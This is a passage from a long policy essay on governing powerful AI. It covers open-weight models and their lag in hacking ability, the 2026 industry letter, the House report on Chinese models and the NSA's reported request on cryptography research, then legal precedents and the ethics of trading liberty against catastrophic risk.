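AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. Barry's later figure does not suggest that it is still narrowing, though the two groups used different tests. Individual models can also be further behind, and FutureSearch notes that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier.

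All these estimates count from the date a closed model came out. Its developer may have had it for months by then, and may have stronger unreleased models. The hacking figures also can't be applied to biology, and AISI gives this warning about its own results.

#### What a few months are worth

Schneier thought a ban would only delay the problem, and also argued that a model's danger depends on its harness as well as its weights. The harness is the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. A company in Prague used a better harness to reproduce some of Mythos's verified hacking abilities with a much smaller and cheaper model. Programmers can improve harnesses without a data centre, so open models can catch up even when nobody publishes new weights.

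Fasano and colleagues defend the restriction of Mythos Preview on the grounds that defenders can do a lot in a few months, pointing to the flaws that the Project Glasswing partners found in the meantime. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview with similar abilities. Zhipu held back the model's weights for another two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

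Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. If defenders repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week, about a third are still open after five months, compared with about 80% if they repair 1% a week. A five-month delay therefore helps far more at the faster rate, so a government that restricts a model should also pay for repairs. The Firefox result makes speed even more important, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is before many users have installed the update.

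People who run open-model companies think openness helps defenders catch up. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They can both be right about different targets, since a large software company with its own security staff gains a great deal from a free model, while a small hospital has nobody to run it.

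### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American developers complain that Chinese rivals do this on a large scale without permission.

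American companies responded on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia and Meta also signed. The signatories argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, create competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for its abuse.

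The letter began with 25 organisations and had more than 270 by 3 August, according to Scott. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which made the leading closed models, did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google joined within days. Many signatories had commercial reasons to support the letter. For example, Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and DoorDash uses Chinese models.

Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter. Amodei wrote for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted three other measures:

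- stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

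Masnick replied on Techdirt (2026) that Amodei opposed a ban while asking for measures that would make good open models harder to build. He argued that if tests catch dangerous models, a developer's use of distillation makes no difference to safety, so action against distillation would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also expected compulsory testing to become so expensive that only large companies could afford it.

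His point about distillation is strong if the aim is to keep dangerous models from the public. But Amodei's main fear was that China's government would get a more powerful model than the United States has, and it could use such a model without publishing it. Slowing distillation might help prevent that. It might also make open models take longer to catch up, which would give defenders more time. But it would also reduce competition for Anthropic, so the company's support for the measure isn't evidence of its motive either way.

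Masnick's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When volunteers find a flaw in an open program, its maintainers can publish a fixed version, and honest users want to install it. But an attacker who has the weights of a model with weak safeguards will keep the old version.

### Chinese models and the House report

The July argument was partly about trade, and the later debate in Congress was more so. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models.

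The chairmen compared these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model might be harder to remove, because other companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from.

Their report contains several arguments. One way to separate them is to ask whether each would still apply if an American company had published the same model.

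| Argument | Kind of reason | Would it apply to an identical American model? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can remove the safeguards and use the model for hacking | Safety | Yes |
| The model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss | Safety and national security | Partly, though there would be less reason to suspect a foreign government |
| American companies may come to depend on developers that answer to Beijing | National security | No |
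| State support lets Chinese developers undercut American prices | Trade | No |
| Chinese developers copied abilities from American models | Trade and national security | No |

The committees' remedies fit the last four arguments better than the first. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That could keep a model with a hidden fault out of a power station, but it would not stop a hacker from downloading GLM-5.3.

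The committees also want the government to support an American open-weight programme. This makes sense as trade policy, since the chairmen think American companies choose Chinese models partly because they lack a good domestic alternative. But it could backfire on safety, because an American model with the same hacking ability and the same removable safeguards would be just as useful to criminals. The White House's review framework already exempts open-weight models, so a powerful American one might be released with less official scrutiny than a closed one.

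The chairmen have a stronger case on hacking than on how quickly China is catching up. They wrote that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 resembles a model the company announced about five months earlier supports this claim, but Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months does not. The difference of a month or two would hardly change the policy, because a restriction gives defenders roughly half a year on either estimate.

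### Withholding research on cryptography

A research finding can be dangerous even if no model is released with it. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered.

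In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders can't check that assurance while the findings are secret. They could check other results that Anthropic published on 30 November, including a new attack on a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the US standards, though the panel expects people to improve it. Publication let independent experts reassure the public about the standards and warn that stronger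 attacks may follow.

There is still good reason to withhold some findings for a time. A browser company can repair a flaw in days, but replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government networks takes years. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can also read them once a method is available. Officials can reduce the harm of secrecy by telling people they need to change their encryption without revealing how to break it. US officials urged a faster switch that week.

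The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, objected to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. If another laboratory can find the same weakness with its own AI, a pause gives that laboratory time to find it first. Cryptographers also need research to learn which replacements are safe.

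Her argument is strongest where rediscovery is likely, and it applies less to a method that only one unreleased model can find. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it can have a reason to keep a weakness secret for longer than repairs require.

#### Voluntary review in the 1980s

The National Security Agency tried to limit cryptography research in the 1970s, when academics began publishing work on encryption that the agency had expected to keep to itself, including the methods that now protect online payments. In 1977, one of its employees warned an engineering society by letter that publication might break export law. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked universities to help find an arrangement acceptable to both sides.

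In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a trial of voluntary review for cryptography research. Researchers could send their papers to the National Security Agency before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material. An advisory committee with outside members would consider disputes, but the author would make the final decision. One member of the study group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978, and he thought restraints would damage both research and the security of ordinary people's data.

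Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency objected to few of them. The scheme gradually fell out of use, and public cryptography flourished. The best-known objection came in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new methods of encryption. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a reviewer had given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year, and no evident disaster followed.

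An older case gives more support to secrecy. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the encryption standard DES discovered a powerful way to attack such systems. They made DES resistant to it and, after discussions with the US National Security Agency, kept the method secret. Academics published it about 16 years later. DES users were protected throughout, but designers who did not know about the attack could not defend against it. FEAL, a Japanese system published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

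Voluntary review in the 1980s was less demanding than the reported 2026 request because it covered what researchers published, not whether they could do the work. Hundreds of academics could also ignore it with few consequences, whereas two companies that need the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. Secrecy might be easier to maintain now because fewer people know the findings, but it would be useless if a competitor's AI reached the same findings, which could happen without any leak.

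### Code, bomb designs and the law

If AI companies refused to keep their research secret, the US government might struggle to stop them from publishing it. The government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, and it may neither own nor control a company's mathematical discovery. A court order against publication would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

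The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let readers build one at home. His argument was about marginal risk, and so was the magazine's reply that the information was already public.

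In September 1979, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained similar information. The government dropped the case before a higher court ruled on it, and the article appeared that November. The judge had also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Congress has passed no equivalent law for cryptography or AI.

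By contrast, the appeals panel that ruled for Daniel Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States* in 1999 held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. A dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly functional. The distinction between expression and function had already proved hard to draw under the government's own rules. In 1994, officials let people export a printed book containing encryption code but not a computer disk with the same code.

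The Bernstein ruling would not settle the status of weights even if the full court had let it stand. The panel considered only source code, which people write and read, and expressed no opinion on the machine-readable version. Weights are closer to the machine-readable version, but researchers study them to learn how a model works, and publishing them may be the only way to let others check the results.

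Other courts have taken a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must also consider what the code does. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The court found the order lawful because it targeted the program's function, served an important purpose and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

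A court that applied this approach to weights would have to ask what a restriction achieves. The government would have a reasonable case for restricting a model that gives attackers a serious new ability, especially if defenders needed time to prepare, but a much weaker case if the model adds nothing to what people can already download.

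## Weighing an uncertain catastrophe against known costs

A court that asks what a restriction achieves may have to consider a small change in the chance of a disaster nobody has ever seen. Better evidence could narrow the estimates. But two people who agreed on every estimate, including when powerful AI will arrive, could still disagree about:

- how much a small or unknown probability should count
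- whether a government may infringe one person's rights to make others safer
- who should bear the cost
- which losses people could later reverse
- who may decide

### A calculation with a missing number

Suppose a measure lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people on Earth by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the lives by the change in probability gives 80,000 lives saved in expectation, which is the average if the world could take the same gamble many times. The world takes it only once, and the measure will almost certainly make no difference. But by expected-value reasoning, the measure is worth as much as a law that was sure to save 80,000 people, and such a law would justify a great deal of inconvenience.

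Now suppose the measure also gives officials a power that could help someone establish a lasting tyranny. To compare the two dangers, one has to judge how bad tyranny would be. If it is a tenth as bad as the death of everyone, it counts as 800 million deaths, and the result depends on how much the measure raises the chance of it:

| Added chance of lasting tyranny | Expected loss, in equivalent lives | Net result |
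|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | 79,200 saved |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 72,000 saved |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | 720,000 lost |

Nobody has measured that added chance, and historians can't estimate it from past cases. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 comparable laws, none of which had led to a lasting tyranny.

The size of the benefit is also a guess. If the measure lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 instead, it would be worth having unless it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 1 in 100. Some measures might also make tyranny less likely. The MIRI team mainly fears that nobody could control a superintelligence built in a race, but it also warned that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would give a handful of people enormous power. A halt could prevent either outcome, and both effects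 would then count in its favour.

The calculation also leaves out ordinary losses, some of which would hardly change the result. If a billion people each spent 20 minutes proving who they were, the time lost would equal about 540 lifetimes of 70 years, far less than the 80,000 lives the measure saves. Delay could do much more harm. If a new model would help doctors save a million people a year, holding it back for a month would lead to about 83,000 deaths, slightly more than the measure prevents. There is no agreed way to value other losses, such as a dissident no longer daring to ask questions.

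The calculation also leaves out people who are not yet born. Bostrom has argued that so many people could live in the future that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives today. Counting them does not settle the matter, because permanent tyranny would harm them too. If including them made both losses a million times larger, the break-even chance of tyranny would still be 1 in 10,000. Including them favours the measure only if people would eventually escape from tyranny, since nobody recovers from extinction.

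### Small and unknown probabilities

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, distrust calculations of this kind. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they compare some to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that an expected-value calculation can still favor handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest that society could avoid this by setting a minimum level of plausibility and ignoring any danger below it.

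That rule would exclude a far-fetched danger, but it should not exclude a measure just because its effect is small. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may think one law would cut it to 9.999%. A thousand such laws could cut it to 9%, so a regulator who dismissed each one as trivial would miss a large benefit. Cremer and Kemp reply that people worried about AI usually avoid Pascal's problem by saying the danger is likely. They consider the estimates behind that claim doubtful.

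Waiting for experience may not help much. For years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, no further terrorist attack of that kind succeeded in the United States. The Bush administration took this as evidence that its measures had worked, while some critics thought the threat had been exaggerated. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron wrote in The New York Review of Books that he had the impression another attack would have strengthened both the administration's case and its opponents'. A decade without an AI catastrophe would be just as hard to interpret.

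Governments often turn to the precautionary principle when they can't estimate a danger reliably. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so an AI company would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it.

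The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong version of the precautionary principle as "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). An agency that can inspect every large data centre is also a potential danger, and its supporters can't prove that no future government will abuse it. If whoever creates a risk bears the burden of proof, the agency's supporters bear it as well as the AI company.

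In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) defended special precautions against the worst outcomes, because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a very large loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And regulators may have no usable probabilities, in which case it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

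These reasons also apply to state power. Politicians have an incentive to delay limits on surveillance, because the limits would inconvenience the police immediately, while protection from a future despot might not matter for decades. Choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad requires deciding whether extinction is worse than permanent tyranny. Most people would probably say extinction is worse, but someone who imagines a tyranny full of torture might disagree.

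### Rights as limits

The calculation subtracts one person's loss from another person's gain, which the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought nobody was entitled to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he accepted that someone can sensibly endure pain now to avoid worse pain later, since the same person suffers and benefits. But society is not a person, so if officials sacrifice one citizen for the rest, that citizen loses and other people gain.

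Nozick therefore treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good end. Suppose a murderer is about to kill three people, and a bystander can prevent this only by killing a fourth, innocent person. Nozick thought the bystander must not do it, even though fewer people would be murdered. On this view, a government may not violate an innocent AI user's rights, however many lives it expects to save by doing so.

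Nozick's theory protects an AI company less than it protects an innocent user. Nozick thought people could sometimes forbid a risky activity if they compensated those who lost something important. For example, a driver with epilepsy who was forbidden to drive might need money for taxis. A developer whose model could kill people is more like that driver than like the bystander's victim. The people the model endangers also have rights, and they never agreed to the risk. The theory therefore gives someone focused on catastrophic risk a reason to restrain developers, but much less reason to search millions of harmless customers.

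Critics doubt that Nozick showed rights to be so strong. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) says he takes an "illicit" step from the claim that rights limit people to some extent to the claim that they limit people entirely. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) tries to supply the missing argument by reasoning that, because people need not sacrifice themselves for the best overall result, others may not force them to do so.

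In a footnote, Nozick left open whether rights must give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers think they must, once enough is at stake, but it is unclear how likely the catastrophe must be before they do. Most people would let the police search a house without a warrant to stop someone from releasing a deadly virus that afternoon. If a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the chance of extinction were also enough, officials could override almost any right, because they could claim an effect that small for almost any measure. But if they had to wait until disaster was nearly certain, they would often act too late.

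### Whose liberty and whose security

Waldron, in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), objected to the way politicians often talk, as if a whole society gives up some liberty and gets more security in return. Zedner (2014), in *Terrorizing Criminal Law*, quotes his alternative, a balance between "the interests of a dissident individual or minority" and those of the whole community.

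Waldron later illustrated the difference in The New York Review of Books. A driver who wears a seat belt gives up a little freedom and becomes safer. When an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because they prayed before boarding, the men lose their liberty and other passengers feel safer. He called this "a game of majorities and minorities". The minority can lose security as well as liberty, as when London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician, in July 2005.

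He also saw the state as a source of danger, and cited a passage in which John Locke mocked people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but feel safe being devoured by lions. A government strong enough to stop every criminal can do far more harm than the criminals.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2014) defends the idea of a trade-off in *Security and Liberty*, describing a frontier of the best available policies. A badly designed policy lies below the frontier, and improving it can increase both liberty and security. On the frontier, society can't have more of one without less of the other. This is a good reply to the claim that clever design can remove every conflict. But totals of liberty and security don't show how either is distributed among people, so the reply doesn't address Waldron's complaint.

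Another reply is that people who are not safe can't enjoy any other right. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) took this possibility seriously and examined it using the philosopher Henry Shue's work on basic rights. The reply supports protecting everyone from violent death, but it is less persuasive as an argument for making people who are already fairly safe slightly safer.

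A safeguard against extinction is fairer than removing the Muslim passengers in one respect, because everyone benefits, including a refugee whom an AI company turns away for lack of a passport. But the safeguard lowers the refugee's own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, which is about the average American's risk of dying on the roads in a month. Most people accept that risk to keep driving, so the refugee might reasonably prefer to keep the chatbot.

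Waldron warned against relying only on such individual odds. He argued that security is partly a collective good, because it lets people live together and carry on their usual ways of life. The refugee also has reasons to care whether everyone else survives. But the total of 80,000 lives does not by itself justify asking one group to give up much more than others for the same protection.

### Which losses people could reverse

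A lost vote is easier to reverse than a lost species, but "irreversible" covers more than one kind of loss. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forward. The death of a patient waiting for a delayed medical model is irreversible too. Sunstein therefore distinguishes the value of keeping future options open from the particular harm of losing something unique.

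In 2006, Sunstein advised regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is to buy an "option", which means giving something up now to be able to prevent the harm later. A developer that holds back a model's weights for three months preserves an option, since it can still publish them afterwards but can't hold them back once they are published. The strongest reason to treat extinction differently from other losses is that it would end every option.

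A legislature can repeal a law, but it cannot undo all of its effects. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. The National Security Agency later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the public learned the details only when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013. Congress ended the programme in 2015. A democracy can therefore take back a surveillance power, but in this case that took a leak and well over a decade, and nobody could have reversed a theft of the records.

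A legislature can also give a safeguard an expiry date, so it can later drop the safeguard without having to agree on a repeal. This works only if legislators are willing to let the safeguard expire. Several Patriot Act powers had expiry dates, and Congress repeatedly renewed them before three lapsed in 2020.

Some options are dangerous even while unused. A switch for turning off AI chips, installed early and left dormant, would carry much the same risk as the dormant surveillance system that Bostrom called "turnkey totalitarianism".

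### Who may decide

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to have much more influence over which risks society takes. They complain that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk and recommends policies that everyone else would have to live with. They cite Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as an example of what this can lead to.

They also fear that officials will use the threat of extinction to escape normal limits, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters which found that, after accounting for severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. This is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, because countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways. The American nuclear system is better evidence for their concern, because the threat of sudden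 war was used to justify letting the president alone order an attack that could kill millions.

Their proposed remedy includes surveys and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence, discuss a policy and vote on it. They give three arguments for this remedy, and each faces a serious objection.

Cremer and Kemp argue that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. But many of those people are foreigners or not yet born, so they can't vote in the country that makes the decision. Cremer and Kemp suggest that assemblies could include citizens from around the world, although no such assembly can bind the United States or China.

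They also expect diverse groups to make better judgments, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperformed a group of the most able ones. In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem did not support such broad conclusions about society. An assembly also can't easily judge a hacking test whose questions the government has to keep secret, though it could decide how much risk is acceptable and let experts do the testing.

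Finally, Cremer and Kemp think voters would block extreme measures because they would not want to be among the victims. That motive gives little protection when the victims are other people. In a 2017 survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Elected legislators also passed the Patriot Act, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. Cremer and Kemp could answer that neither case involved the long, informed discussion they recommend. Even with such discussion, minorities would need rights that an assembly could not vote away.

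#### What surveys have asked

Survey questions about AI safeguards seldom mention their drawbacks. One exception is a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group. It found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, so it can't show what people would choose if a safeguard required companies to collect more data.

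AI researchers were much more divided about how fast AI should progress. The 2023 survey of researchers at leading conferences also asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. The question did not mention licences, monitoring or any other way of slowing progress. Some respondents might have objected to such measures.

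Pollsters have asked more directly about liberty in surveys on terrorism. The Pew Research Center asked whether the average person would need to "give up some civil liberties" to curb terrorism. In September 2001, 55% of Americans said yes and 35% no. By 2011, 40% said yes and 54% no. A government that acted on public opinion just after a disaster might therefore adopt measures that the public would later reject.

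In a survey soon after the 2001 attacks, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver found that Black Americans were much less willing than white Americans to trade civil liberties for security, even after allowing for other factors. People who distrusted the government were also less willing. Both results fit Waldron's argument, since people who expect the police to watch them have more to lose.

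### Two readers and one identity check

A hypothetical law requires every user of a capable chatbot to show an identity document. A catastrophe-focused reader and a harm-focused reader both accept forecasts that the law will lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, raise the chance of lasting tyranny by the same amount, and lock out 100,000 honest people who can't safely show a document.

The catastrophe-focused reader thinks tyranny would be a tenth as bad as extinction, so the law saves 72,000 lives in expectation. This reader regrets the lockouts but thinks the government could compensate people or verify them another way. A legislature could repeal the law if it worked badly, but extinction would be permanent. Because an attack might come soon, the reader would let an expert agency start the checks and have legislators review them a year later.

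The harm-focused reader may think a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The expected benefit and loss are then both 80,000 lives, so the 100,000 lockouts make the law harmful on balance. This reader might oppose the law even without that judgment. The people locked out did nothing to create the danger, and many are refugees or dissidents who already have little protection. If immigration officers obtained the records, repealing the law later would not bring back anyone they had deported. This reader would rather make the company remove the dangerous capability at its own expense, and would want the people most likely to be locked out to have a say before any checks began.

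A narrower law, covering only people who wanted advanced help with biology or hacking, could bring the two readers closer to agreement. It would lock out far fewer refugees and create far fewer records, and might prevent nearly as many attacks. The readers would still have to agree on who decides which capabilities need a check, because an official with that power could later require one for help with organising a protest.
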